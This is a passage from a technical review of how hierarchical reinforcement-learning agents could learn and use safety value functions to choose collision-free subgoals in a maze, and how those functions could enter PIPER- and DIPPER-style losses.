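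Discounting also shortens an estimate's effective horizon, and it can make the worst margin positive even when the path includes a violation. With γ = 0.99, the discounted worst margin for subgoal A is −0.13, which is correctly negative. With γ = 0.9 it is +0.42, so a designer who treats positive values as safe would approve a path that is too close to a wall for three steps.

Reachability methods discount anyway because, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, the undiscounted equation is not a *contraction*. A contraction brings any two different estimates closer together with each update, so training settles on a single answer. Suppose the gripper stays where it is with a margin of 3. The undiscounted equation is then M = min{3, M}, which is true when M is 3, 0 or −50. With any discount factor below 1, the only solution is 3.

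A two-level agent can avoid this problem. Each turn ends after a known number of steps, so the program can start from the margin at the last step and work backwards without discounting. The network then needs the number of steps left as an input, because the same position can be safe with one step left but dangerous with ten.

Reachability values can also be learned for larger systems than exact methods have handled, which have at most about six state variables. Fisac and colleagues learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18, and checked some results against known solutions. The survey by Ganai and colleagues includes a later method with 112 inputs from a laser sensor, about as many as the 113 numbers in PIPER's maze. However, a method that handles more inputs doesn't necessarily learn accurate values.

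### What the program stores

The higher level's replay buffer can't train most of these estimates because it doesn't record what happened between checkpoints. The lower level's buffer is a better starting point because it stores the state, subgoal, action and next state for every step. The program only has to add the collision cost or the margin.

The simplest way to learn the turn cost is to wait until the turn ends and count the collisions. If the gripper collided on three steps, training moves the estimated turn cost for that state and subgoal towards 3. For the collision probability, the program labels the turn as safe or unsafe and trains a classifier with the same cross-entropy loss that PIPER uses for preferences. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a method for self-driving cars, trains its critic this way to predict collisions within a fixed number of future steps. Ju and colleagues do the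 same for falls, but give an unsafe label less weight when the fall came later, since the earlier state may have had little to do with it.

Counting has the drawback that each label describes the policy that made the turn. The alternative is the *Bellman target*, in which the program combines what happened on one step with the network's own estimate for the next state. For the collision probability, a single update could work like this:

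1. The program samples a stored step, with state s, subgoal g, action a and next state s′.
2. It runs the current lower-level policy in s′, with the same subgoal, to get the next action a′.
3. It computes the target y = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γQ̄(s′,g,a′). Here Q̄ is a copy of the network that changes more slowly, which keeps the target steady.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (Q(s,g,a) − y)².

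On the last step of a turn, I(s′) replaces Q̄ because the turn has no later steps in which something could go wrong. V^s(s,g) is then the average of −Q(s,g,a) over the actions the lower level would take now.

The network takes the action as an input so that the program can keep using old data. If a stored step shows that a certain movement from a certain position hit the post, that remains true after the lower level stops making this movement. The second step of the update uses the current policy, which accounts for changes in how often the lower level makes the movement. PIPER has no similar way to correct its preference labels.

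### Whose behaviour does the estimate describe?

V^s has to predict the behaviour of the lower level in use, whereas reachability analysis usually determines whether some policy could stay safe from a given state. The distinction matters because a perfectly careful lower level might pass through a gate without touching it, while the agent's actual lower level cuts the corner because its reward favours speed.

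Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) make this distinction precise in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. A policy's safe set contains the states from which that policy stays safe. The maximal safe set contains the states from which at least one policy can stay safe, so it is at least as large. If V^s described the maximal set, the higher level would send the gripper to subgoals from which some policy can stay safe, even if the lower level's policy cannot.

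A policy's safe set also changes whenever the policy does. Rao and colleagues learn a safety estimate and the agent's policy together, using a larger step size for the safety estimate. As training goes on, the policy's step size shrinks toward zero relative to the estimate's, so the policy barely changes while the estimate catches up. They prove that this converges only for problems small enough to list every state in a table. With neural networks, they report stable training and almost no violations in the final tests. A designer could apply the same principle in PIPER by updating V^s several times for each update of the lower level.

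Srinivasan and colleagues encountered the opposite problem, where the estimate lags behind an improving policy. They warn that training on all past experience can make the critic overestimate the danger. Early in training, reckless actions may have followed a careful one, and the critic then rates the careful action as dangerous. They therefore train the safety critic only on a second, smaller buffer of attempts by the latest policy.

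The critic worked well in three simulated settings. The agent first learned in an environment where failure was acceptable, and the critic then ruled out risky actions while the agent learned a harder task. A four-legged robot fell in about 5% of attempts while learning to run faster, roughly a third of the rate without the critic. In a navigation task with two pits of lava, the designer could choose the level of risk by setting a limit on the estimated probability of failure. The agent took the long way round when the limit was 0.05 and crossed the narrow bridge between the pits when it was 0.2. The critic could also be too cautious. With it, a robot hand rotating a cube dropped the cube less often but did worse at the task.

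Those safety critics estimated the risk of single actions under a policy that avoided actions the critic rated as risky. V^s would instead have to estimate safety under PIPER's lower-level policy, which has no such restriction.

### When collisions become rare

If the agent improves, its recent attempts contain fewer collisions. If only 1% of turns involve a collision, a classifier that labels every turn safe is right 99% of the time. A batch of 100 turns then contains one unsafe example on average, and more than a third of batches contain none.

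Ju and colleagues warn that the critic can also forget dangers it has already learned. They keep safe and unsafe examples in two separate buffers and draw a fixed share of every batch from each, so old failures stay in the training data. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) also uses two buffers, with half of each batch safe and half unsafe, to keep early crashes from dominating the data. Its simulated car drives almost at random early in training and crashes constantly, which can make the risk predictor overly cautious.

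Fixing the share of unsafe turns in each batch inflates the estimated risks. If 1% of all turns are unsafe but they make up half of every batch, a classifier learns odds that are 99 times too high. A subgoal with a true collision risk of 1% then gets an estimate of 50%, and one with a true risk of 10% gets about 92%. The estimates still rank subgoals correctly, but they would make the agent far too cautious if the designer weighed them against task reward. Dividing the estimated odds by 99 corrects this, as long as the program tracks the true share of unsafe turns.

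Random sampling can't guarantee enough safety-critical examples, so *Real-DRL* (2025) includes more of them in its batches when the machine is close to the edge of its safe range. Another option is to create the missing examples. *ScenePilot* (2026) trains a policy to steer simulated traffic into near misses, and trains its risk critic on 400,000 steps of the resulting encounters. It also adds a term based on distance, so the critic can learn from steps without a collision. In PIPER's maze, a designer could create similar examples by starting some attempts right beside a gatepost.

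Keeping old failures for longer conflicts with the advice to train only on recent attempts. The better choice seems to depend on the type of target. A label such as "this turn ended in a collision" describes the result of an old policy, so a large store of old failures will make the critic too pessimistic about the current one. If the target is instead a Bellman target computed with the current policy's next action, the same old steps are harmless, and the rare ones that end at a wall are especially useful.

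None of the work on separate buffers directly tests how much the buffers contribute. Ju and colleagues compared their complete method with two others on flat and uneven ground, with either sudden pushes or random errors in the robot's actions. Their method had the highest success rate overall, and its advantage was greatest when disturbances were frequent. This is good evidence for the complete method, but the critic's other components may account for much of the advantage.

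### Subgoals nobody has tried

A neural network gives every subgoal a safety value, including subgoals the agent has never pursued. Training does not directly determine the values of those subgoals, so one in an unvisited room may get a high value only because the network extends a pattern it learned elsewhere.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their agent stays within its risk limit, but only if the critic is exact and the training data covers every state and action that comes up later. They leave unfamiliar inputs to future work. The problem is more serious in a two-level agent because the higher level can choose any position on the table as a subgoal, and most positions have never been subgoals from most starting points.

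Some of the missing data can be derived from stored steps, because whether a movement hits a wall does not depend on which subgoal the gripper was pursuing. The program can take a stored step, replace its subgoal, and compute a new Bellman target with the action the lower level would take towards the new subgoal. This works as long as the buffer contains movements like the ones the lower level would make. For a subgoal across the table, the calculation soon reaches positions and actions unlike any in the buffer.

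Where data is missing, the usual remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that start from different random settings and learn the same task. Their estimates tend to be close together on familiar inputs and further apart on unfamiliar ones. Suppose five networks estimate the chance of a safe turn at 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The average is 0.75, but a cautious designer can use the average of the lowest two, which is 0.50. Ju and colleagues combine their critics using this kind of average over the worst part of a distribution, called *conditional value at risk*. In an example run, the combined estimate dropped sharply when the networks' estimates were far apart, and most corrections to the robot's actions happened at those moments.

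An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If every network learns from the same outdated collisions, their estimates will all be wrong in the same direction and close to one another.

### Choosing the overestimates

Training the higher level to prefer subgoals with a high V^s creates a further error, even if the estimate is right on average. Suppose ten subgoals would each lead to three collision steps in a turn, and the network's estimates of that number are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. With a hundred subgoals, it will be about 0.5. The higher level picks the subgoal with that lowest estimate, but the turn still has three collision steps. The error grows with the number of subgoals available, and PIPER's higher level can choose from a continuous range of positions.

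Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. For two standard constraint methods, they compared the critic's estimate with the true discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods substantially and consistently underestimated the cost during training in several environments. Bellman targets make the bias worse because an error at one state enters the targets for the states before it.

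Their remedy, MICE, adds an extra cost near places where something went wrong before. The program keeps a memory of recent unsafe states. For each new state it finds the ten most similar ones and computes

extra cost = √(sum of similarities), where similarity = ξ / (distance² + ξ)

With ξ = 0.001, an identical state has a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls to a half at a distance of only about 0.03. The extra cost is therefore very local. The critic's target becomes

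c + β × extra cost + γQ(s′,a′)

The program compares the critic's cost estimates with the costs of recent attempts. It raises the weight β when the critic has been underestimating the cost and lowers it when the critic has been overestimating.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. It reduced violations considerably, with reward similar to or better than the other methods'. In the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The critic's bias came close to zero.

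A simpler method is to add the same constant to every cost estimate. Gao and colleagues tried constants of 3, 5 and 15, and all three reduced the reward. A constant of 5 even led to more violations than 3. Raising every subgoal's estimated cost by 5 also wouldn't change their order, so the higher level would still favor subgoals whose costs are underestimated. The added cost helps only if it is larger for some subgoals than for others.

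MICE relies on an accurate collision signal, which its simulated environments provided. Its memory also stores only dangers the agent has already encountered, so it offers no protection at a gatepost the gripper has never touched.

Errors show up quickly in a two-level agent, because the program can compare the predicted turn cost with the actual one fifteen steps after picking a subgoal. If the chosen subgoals are consistently worse than predicted, the estimate is too optimistic about them. These turns then enter the buffer and correct the estimate, though some collisions happen along the way. The opposite error lasts longer. If the network wrongly rates a subgoal as dangerous, the higher level avoids it and collects no new data to show that it was safe. Ensembles and other cautious estimates make that error more common, so the agent may never use a safe gate unless it sometimes tries subgoals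 rated as risky.

### A value of zero as a certificate

All the estimates so far are predictions, and a designer has to decide how far to trust them. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Certificated Actor-Critic*, define a safety value with one special number, zero, that guarantees safety. (They call the method hierarchical because it trains in two stages, first for safety and then for reaching the goal. It has no subgoals.)

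The method starts from a *control barrier function* h(s), which is at least 0 in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The margin m is a simple example. The agent loses reward if h falls too quickly:

r = min(h(s′) − (1 − α₀)h(s), 0)

With α₀ = 0.2, the margin can shrink by up to a fifth per step without penalty, so the gripper may move from a margin of 3 cm to 2.4 cm. If it moves to 1 cm instead, it receives −1.4, even though it hasn't touched anything. Without discounting, the turn towards subgoal A totals −2.08 and the turn towards B totals −3.2, so this definition also rates A as safer.

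The safety value is the discounted total of these rewards. No reward is positive, so the total is zero only if every reward is zero. In that case, h keeps at least 80% of its value on every step, so it can never become negative if it starts at 0 or above. A safety value of zero in a safe starting state therefore guarantees that the policy stays safe from then on.

The value can be negative even without a collision, as when a gripper approaches a wall too quickly but stops in time. Sometimes no policy can achieve a value of zero, for instance when a robot starts too close to an obstacle to avoid it.

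The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- h has to be negative whenever the robot is in danger, so a barrier function that leaves out an obstacle certifies nothing about it.
- The value has to be exact. A neural network has some error and will hardly ever return exactly zero.
- The policy must not change, because the value describes only the policy that produced it.

A value close to zero is a much weaker guarantee of safety than a value of exactly zero. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 at step 500 lowers the starting value by less than 0.01, so a serious violation late in an episode barely changes it. A value near zero is more informative over a short turn. If the undiscounted total over one turn is −0.1 and the gripper starts in a safe state, the same reasoning shows that h never falls below −0.1 during that turn. For a deterministic lower level, a designer could use this bound to create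 a safety buffer by defining h with an extra 0.1 cm of distance. If the movements vary, the value is only an average, and the worst trip can be well below it.

In practice, Xie and colleagues use exp(r) as the reward instead of r. With r, a step can never add reward, only lose it, so the agent might gain by crashing early, as with PIPER's −1 per step. With exp(r), each safe step earns 1, and the certificate is the highest possible total instead of zero. PIPER could use r because its turns have a fixed length.

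#### How the certificate fared

Xie and colleagues first tested the critic on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. The critic's values closely matched the share of safe episodes from many starting states. After the first training stage, between 63% and 100% of test episodes were safe, depending on how long that stage lasted. After the second stage, all test episodes were safe.

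The harder test was an underwater robot that had to cross a pool with nine randomly placed obstacles.

| Training | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86% | 11% |
| First stage only (safety) | not applicable | 18% |
| Second stage without the safety restriction | 49% | 51% |
| One reward, half for safety | 48% | 31% |
| One reward, a quarter for safety | 67% | 33% |

The full method did best on both measures, and its comparison with a single mixed reward is some evidence for keeping safety in a separate value function. But a robot with a safety certificate still crashed in one attempt out of nine. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumptions didn't hold. The barrier function used nine distance readings that covered only 120 degrees in front of the robot, so it didn't account for obstacles at the robot's side. The robot also moved forward at a constant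 speed and couldn't stop. Xie and colleagues examined three example scenes, in which the critic favoured actions that avoided the obstacle. These scenes don't show how often its values would have given warning of the actual crashes.

PIPER's maze would suit the method better because the agent has a map of all the walls, which lets a designer compute h in every direction, and because the gripper can stop. The main obstacle is that the lower level keeps changing, and each update invalidates the certificate for every subgoal. A lasting guarantee might be possible only if the designer froze the lower level, and even then the designer would have to allow for the network's error.

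## How would a safe value function change the choice of subgoal?

A safety estimate has no effect until the higher level uses it to choose subgoals. Singh and colleagues suggest that V^s could regularise the higher level towards safe subgoals, but they don't give a formula. A designer can add V^s as an extra term in their derivation for the feasibility value V^L, where it has an obvious place, though the published method doesn't include this extension.

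### Adding V^s to PIPER's derivation

PIPER's derivation starts from a *reference policy*, a set of probabilities for subgoals that the higher level should stay close to. In the published version, the probability of subgoal g is proportional to exp(αV^L(s,g)/β), which favours subgoals the lower level can reach. To favour safe subgoals as well, add V^s with its own weight, η:

π_ref(g|s) = exp((αV^L(s,g) + ηV^s(s,g)) / β) / Z_ref(s)

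Z_ref(s) is the sum of the numerator over all subgoals, so the probabilities add up to 1. The higher level then maximises its reward minus a charge for departing from the reference:

E[r(s,g)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log π(g|s) − log π_ref(g|s) over the subgoals that π picks. It is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as they differ. Inserting the reference policy gives

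E[r + αV^L + ηV^s − β log π(g|s)] − β log Z_ref(s)

The last term is the same whichever subgoal the agent picks in state s, so it can't affect the choice. The rest is largest when

π(g|s) = exp((r + αV^L + ηV^s) / β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. With η = 0, this is PIPER's published solution. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the same result for any reward function and any reference policy. In effect, each subgoal has a score, r + αV^L + ηV^s, and a difference of β between two scores makes the better subgoal about 2.7 times as likely.

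### Three subgoals at a gate

Suppose the gripper is near a gate and can cut the corner beside the gatepost, head for the centre of the gate or stay where it is. Let β = 1 and α = 0.2, and let V^s be minus the expected number of collision steps in the coming turn.

| Subgoal | r | V^L | V^s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner shortcut | 2.0 | −2 | −4 | 1.6 − 4η |
| Doorway centre | 1.5 | −3 | −0.2 | 0.9 − 0.2η |
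| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula turns these scores into probabilities:

| η | Corner shortcut | Doorway centre | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 57% | 26% |
| 1.1 | 2% | 65% | 33% |
| 5 | 0% | 48% | 52% |

A moderate weight makes the doorway the most likely choice, but the agent still cuts the corner about one time in six. If it faces the same choice at two gates, it cuts at least one corner in 31% of attempts. Even at η = 5, the probability is still above zero, at about one in 190 million. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) assumes a reference policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, in which case the best policy does too. The reference policy here meets that assumption as long as V^s is finite.

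Giving V^s too much weight stalls the task. The doorway carries a small risk of 0.2 collision steps, and at η = 5 this subtracts a full point, more than the 0.9 the doorway is otherwise worth. Staying put becomes the most likely choice once η exceeds 4.5, and at η = 10 the agent stands still 75% of the time. Only the reward favours moving, since standing still scores well on both V^L and V^s when the gripper is already at its subgoal and touches nothing. PIPER and DIPPER already risk trivial subgoals when V^L has too much weight, and V^s adds to that risk.

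Lowering β makes the agent more likely to choose the subgoal it already ranks highest, whether or not that subgoal is safe. With η = 1.1, lowering β to 0.25 raises the doorway's probability from 65% to 94%. With η = 0, the same change raises the corner shortcut's probability from 59% to 94%. PIPER's training algorithm has a randomness weight of 0.05, which seems to serve as β in practice. At that setting, the agent in the example would stand still 88% of the time with η = 5.

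Singh and colleagues also list a setting that replaces 20% of actions with random ones during training. If this setting applies to the higher level, that level chooses about three of the 15 subgoals in each maze attempt without using V^s.

The right η also depends on the units of V^s. A turn of 15 steps can have at most 15 collision steps, so η = 0.5 can reduce a subgoal's odds by a factor of up to 1,800. If V^s is minus the collision probability instead, it never falls below −1, and the same η can reduce the odds by a factor of at most 1.65.

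One way to define the safe value function is V^s = log p, where p is the chance of a collision-free turn. The safety term then multiplies each subgoal's weight by p^(η/β). With η = β, a subgoal with a 10% chance of a safe turn keeps a tenth of its weight, and one that is certain to cause a collision keeps none.

### From one choice to fifteen

The formula is exact for a single decision, but in the maze the higher level makes 15 decisions, and each one affects which positions it can reach later. Singh and colleagues write their objective as a sum over the whole attempt, but their solution contains only the current reward. In the maze, that reward is −1 for any subgoal that doesn't bring the gripper to the final goal. If all three options have r = −1, the agent stays put 45% of the time even with η = 0, more often than it picks either of the other options.

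A sequence needs the long-run value Q*(s,g) in place of r:

π(g|s) ∝ exp((Q*(s,g) + αV^L + ηV^s) / β)

Q*(s,g) = r(s,g) + E[V*(s′)]

V*(s) = β log Σ π_ref(g|s) exp(Q*(s,g) / β)

Here s′ is the state at the next checkpoint, and the sum runs over subgoals. V* is 0 after the last turn, so the program can work backwards from there. V* is a soft version of the maximum, in which the best subgoals get the most weight. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives this recursion for a general sequence of choices. In the three-subgoal example, the values 2.0, 1.5 and 0 make most sense as long-run values. PIPER's training algorithm estimates long-run values, so the gap is more in the derivation than in the method.

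Z_ref(s) also plays a different role when the agent makes a sequence of choices. It can't affect a choice within one state, but the agent's choices determine which states it visits. Suppose every subgoal has a V^s of −4 in a narrow room and 0 in a wide room. The reference policy compares subgoals only with others available from the same state, so V^s cancels out in both rooms. The agent can therefore follow the reference policy in the narrow room without a penalty, and a V^s that covers only one turn gives it no reason to choose the wide room.

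PIPER avoids this problem for V^L by dropping Z_ref and adding αV^L to the score of each checkpoint. The same treatment of V^s gives

label total = Σ [r^s + αV^L(s,g) + ηV^s(s,g)]

If V^s covers one turn, this is the earlier collision penalty with predicted collisions instead of counted ones. Prediction helps because a subgoal beside a gatepost scores badly even if the gripper happened to miss the post in that attempt. The program can also recompute old labels with the latest V^s, whereas an old collision count reflects only the lower level as it was at the time. The label still records only which attempt won, so V^s would have a more graded effect in the higher level's training objective than through the labels.

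### Counting the same collision many times

Adding V^s at every checkpoint works only if V^s covers only the current turn. Suppose a route leads to one collision step in turn 10, and V^s predicts this correctly from the start. A one-turn V^s is −1 at the tenth checkpoint and 0 at all the others, for a total of −1. An end-of-episode V^s is −1 at each of the first ten checkpoints, for a total of −10, because the same collision is counted ten times.

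End-of-episode totals can reverse which of two attempts looks safer. If one attempt scrapes a post for three steps in turn 2 and another does so for one step in turn 12, their one-turn totals are −3 and −1. Their end-of-episode totals are −6 and −12, so the attempt with more contact looks safer. Changing η can't fix this, because the error depends on when the collision happens.

An end-of-episode estimate is useful if it appears only once in each decision, next to the long-run task value Q.

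| What V^s covers | Added to every checkpoint's reward | Added once, beside Q |
|---|---|---|
| The coming turn | Counts each collision once | Ignores danger in later turns |
| The rest of the episode | Counts later collisions repeatedly | Counts each collision once |

Gorbov and colleagues first gave their agent only a model of whether the subgoal itself was in a safe place. The higher level learned to pick safe places behind obstacles, which forced the lower level into a long detour. They therefore added a critic that estimates the collision cost of the rest of the episode. The critic learns from the cost collected in each turn. They put its estimate in the policy's objective, alongside Q, rather than in the reward, so a future collision counts once in each decision.

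A possible weakness of the paper's rule for adjusting the weight on this critic is that it compares the cost from the current checkpoint onwards with the budget for the whole episode. For example, if each of 15 turns has two collision steps, the remaining cost falls from 30 at the start to 2 at the last checkpoint and averages 16. If the program averages over checkpoints, a budget of 20 looks satisfied even though the attempt's total cost is 30. Comparing the budget only with the estimate at the start of each attempt would avoid this.

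PIPER's V^L term already counts some of the journey to a subgoal more than once, because V^L covers the whole journey even when the journey takes longer than a turn. A subgoal 40 steps away that stays in place for three turns contributes about −33, −22 and −10 over those turns. PIPER's α is so small that this hardly matters, but η would have to be much larger to affect safety.

### Where V^s would enter DIPPER's loss

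DIPPER has no reward model, so V^s has to go into the preference loss. In the expanded paper, Singh and colleagues define a regularised reward for each checkpoint, R = r + λ(V^L − V^L_*), where V^L_* is the value that the best possible lower level would achieve. They then show that

ΣR = V*(s₀) + Σ β log π(g|s)

where s₀ is the starting state. Adding ηV^s to R and solving for the task reward r gives a new version of the loss, which is again an extension of their work:

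loss = −log σ( Σ[β log π(g₁|s₁) − λG₁ − ηV^s₁] − Σ[β log π(g₂|s₂) − λG₂ − ηV^s₂] )

G stands for V^L − V^L_*, and trajectory 1 is the preferred one. V*(s₀) cancels only if both trajectories have the same starting state and goal. PIPER's mazes are random, so the program should compare trajectories from the same maze. Otherwise, a trajectory could be ranked lower just because its maze had narrower gates.

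The minus sign in front of ηV^s looks wrong but is correct. The safety term acts like the target margin γ₀ in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), which writes the general loss as −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ₀), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winner and the loser. A larger margin makes training push the two scores further apart. Here the margin is η times the safety difference, so training pushes for a larger lead when the preferred attempt is also safer. With a plus sign, it would push for a smaller lead in that case.

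The margin's effect depends on the label. In the crossings from the discussion of extra rewards, Clean and Scraping arrive at the same time, but Scraping has 12 collision steps. With β = 1, η = 0.2, a one-turn V^s and no V^L term, the margin is 2.4. If the label is a tie, the loss is smallest when the policy makes Clean's sequence of subgoals 11 times as likely as Scraping's. The safety term therefore works well where PIPER labels a clean crossing and a scrape as a tie. But the published loss covers only pairs with a winner, and if the program discards ties, V^s never has this effect.

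Shortcut beats Clean on speed, and the safety term has much less effect in this comparison. The margin is −2.4, which initially reduces the push towards Shortcut to a sixth of its strength. But the automatic rule gives the same label every time, so training keeps making Shortcut more likely. If the labels had included a penalty of 0.2 per collision step, Clean would have won. Inconsistent human labels would also help. If people who judged only speed chose Shortcut 88% of the time, the best log-probability gap would be 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, which slightly favours Clean.

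Training language models involves a similar conflict between helpful answers and safe ones. SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, swaps the labels when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, and adds a fixed margin to every pair with one safe and one unsafe answer. The margin is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the training objective. In the maze, swapping would rank Clean above Shortcut, but it would also rank an attempt that never moved above any crossing with even one touch.

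*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses a loss closer to the one with V^s. It trains a separate model on harmlessness preferences and uses that model's scores as the margin. None of the three ways it tried to set up the margin model was clearly best. This is weak evidence that the design details of V^s may not matter much, but a language model's margin can stay fixed, whereas V^s has to change as the lower level changes.

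Measuring V^s against the best achievable safety, following DIPPER's treatment of V^L, would be a mistake because it would hide harm that even a perfect lower level could not avoid. If such a lower level still scraped a certain gate for three steps, the difference would be zero, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the gate.

### Removing dangerous subgoals

The program can also remove every subgoal whose V^s is below a threshold, instead of lowering the probability of dangerous ones. In the three-subgoal example, a threshold of −1 removes the corner shortcut, and the other two subgoals keep their scores without a safety term. The agent then picks the doorway 71% of the time. No value of η makes it pick the doorway that often, because the soft term also penalises the doorway for its small risk. But a threshold of −0.1 removes the doorway too, and the agent never moves.

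Filtering fits the earlier formula if the reference policy gives unsafe subgoals zero probability. The agent then can't choose them, however large the reward. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* notes that as β approaches zero, the recursion becomes ordinary planning over the actions the reference policy allows.

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) apply a risk threshold to single actions. If the estimated risk of a proposed action is too high, a separate recovery policy acts instead. They illustrate the method with a maze in which hitting a wall is a violation. The task policy trains only on task reward because, they argue, optimising for task reward and safety together can make the agent worse at the task.

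Replacing a proposed subgoal creates a problem for learning. Suppose the higher level proposes the corner and the program substitutes the doorway. If the replay buffer stores only the doorway, the higher level never learns what happens when it proposes the corner, so it may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the result of the action that replaced it.

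A two-level agent would need to record both the subgoal the higher level proposed and the one the lower level pursued. The higher level should train on the proposed subgoal and V^s on the pursued one. If V^s trained on the proposed subgoal, it would rate the corner as safe based on trips through the doorway, and the filter would start accepting the corner.

A higher level trained this way also depends on the filter. It may have learned that proposing the corner works well, which is true only while the program replaces that proposal. *FAITH* (2026), a method that also trains its task policy on reward alone, keeps using its filter after training.

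The program also needs a rule for when no subgoal passes. PIPER's subgoals are continuous, so the program might draw 20 candidates from the higher-level policy and discard the unsafe ones. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being safe, all 20 fail about 12% of the time. *FAITH* handles the equivalent case for actions by giving priority to lower harm. In the maze, the program could pick the candidate with the highest V^s. But FAITH's critic would be too optimistic here, because it estimates the safest possible continuation and the higher level can't make the lower level follow it.

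Filtering subgoals with an untrained V^s would be close to arbitrary. Thananjeyan and colleagues first train their critic on recorded violations, which a designer can collect under controlled conditions. Gorbov and colleagues train their cost model on 30,000 random steps taken before training begins.

During training, a filter also stops the agent from trying a gate that V^s wrongly rates as dangerous, so the error persists. With a soft term, the agent still sometimes tries subgoals rated as risky. In a simulator, where collisions do no damage, it seems sensible to train with the soft term and add the filter afterwards.

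### Moving a subgoal to a safe place

A rejected subgoal may be only slightly too close to a wall. Ju and colleagues use a shield that changes an action as little as possible to make it safe according to their critic. The equivalent for subgoals is *projection*, which replaces g with the closest point g′ that satisfies

V^s(s,g′) ≥ threshold

If the higher level picks a point 0.5 cm from a gatepost and the safe region starts at 1 cm, projection moves the subgoal by half a centimetre and preserves the plan, whereas filtering would discard it. The shield of Ju and colleagues is also differentiable, so policy updates during training can account for the correction.

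Projection doesn't consider the task, however. In the three-subgoal example, the result depends on which safe subgoal is closer to the corner.

| Rule | Corner shortcut | Doorway centre | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft term, η = 0.5 | 17% | 57% | 26% |
| Filter at −1 | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| Projection, doorway is closer | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| Projection, current position is closer | 0% | 29% | 71% |

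Projection can also trap the agent. If the higher level picks a point on the far side of a wall, the closest safe point may be just in front of the wall on the near side. The gripper goes there, the higher level picks the same far point again, and projection returns the same safe point at every checkpoint until the attempt ends. Measuring distance in travel steps, as MENTOR does, would help only if the path to the far side also passed the safety test.

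Projection places the subgoal at the threshold, where a small error in V^s can leave it on the unsafe side. If errors in either direction are equally likely, about half of the projected subgoals are less safe than the designer intended. A stricter threshold leaves room for error. Gorbov and colleagues instead give the higher level more reward when the subgoal is more likely to be safe, which moves subgoals further from the boundary.

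## Does a safe subgoal give a safe path?

Weighting, filtering and projection all change the subgoal, which specifies only where a turn should end. The gripper can hit a wall on the way there even if the score for the end point is correct.

Suppose the gripper is 3 cm to the left of a long wall, and the higher level picks a subgoal 3 cm to the right of it. Both points are well clear of the wall, but the straight line between them is 6 cm long and goes through the wall. The nearest gate is 7 cm further down the wall, so the safe route is about 15 cm long.

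The lower level's reward can make this worse. In HIRO and several later methods, the reward is minus the straight-line distance to the subgoal. Pressing against the wall brings the gripper within 3 cm of the subgoal, while in the middle of the gate it is 7.6 cm away, further than when it started. An agent that doesn't look far enough ahead will stay at the wall. Until the gripper reaches the subgoal, PIPER's reward of −1 per step favours neither pressing against the wall nor going round it.

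With a map, the program could reject any subgoal if the straight line from the agent to it crosses a wall. That would be enough for RAPS, whose hand-designed lower level moves in a straight line. A learned lower level may swing wide or cut a corner even when the line is clear. Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan (2022) say in *HiSaRL* that such a controller quite commonly reaches its goal in an unexpected way. Their slides show an agent colliding with an obstacle between two safe subgoals, although the planned path goes round it. The straight-line test can also be too strict, because a lower level that has learned to use the gate can safely reach a subgoal behind the wall.

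### ITES

Gorbov and colleagues' two-level agent, ITES (Imagine To Ensure Safety), is probably the system closest to PIPER's proposal. It has separate safety terms for choosing a subgoal and for travelling to it.

ITES extends HRAC, an earlier two-level method that keeps subgoals within reach of a single turn. HRAC trains a network to place states on an internal map, where states within k steps of each other are less than 1 apart and all others are at least 1.2 apart. The higher level pays a penalty for choosing a subgoal beyond that range. In ITES's maze and arm tasks, the higher level minimises

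loss = −Q + 20 × adjacency penalty − 800 × P(safe) + λQ_c

Q is the long-run task value. P(safe) comes from a *cost model*, a classifier that estimates the probability that the subgoal itself is in a safe place. Q_c is a critic's estimate of the collision cost for the rest of the episode, and λ is a multiplier adjusted automatically to a cost budget.

Gorbov and colleagues added the critic because, with the cost model alone, the higher level had picked safe places behind obstacles. The adjacency penalty should have discouraged these choices, because walking round an obstacle can take more than one turn. But at the published weights, a 0.1 increase in P(safe) offsets an adjacency penalty of 4, which is four times the allowed distance. This may partly explain why the penalty wasn't enough.

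The critic can distinguish the two kinds of subgoal because it is trained on the cost the agent collects along the way. Suppose P(safe) is 0.99 for a point behind a wall and 0.95 for the centre of a gate. The safety term is then 800 × 0.04 = 32 higher for the hidden point. If the agent has 12 collision steps on the way to the hidden point and 1 on the way to the gate, the extra collisions outweigh this advantage in the critic's estimate once λ exceeds about 2.9, other things being equal.

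If an agent has a budget of 25 and a predicted cost of 15, λ keeps shrinking until it reaches 0, and the critic stops affecting the choice of subgoal. Danger along the route therefore affects that choice only when the agent is close to exceeding its budget. This is reasonable if the designer accepts 25 unsafe steps, but not if the designer wants none.

#### Checking the journey in imagination

A robot can also break a safety rule on the way to a well-chosen subgoal, for example by accelerating too hard. ITES therefore trains the lower level to avoid unsafe places as well, using a *world model*, a set of eight networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. With k = 20, each update works like this:

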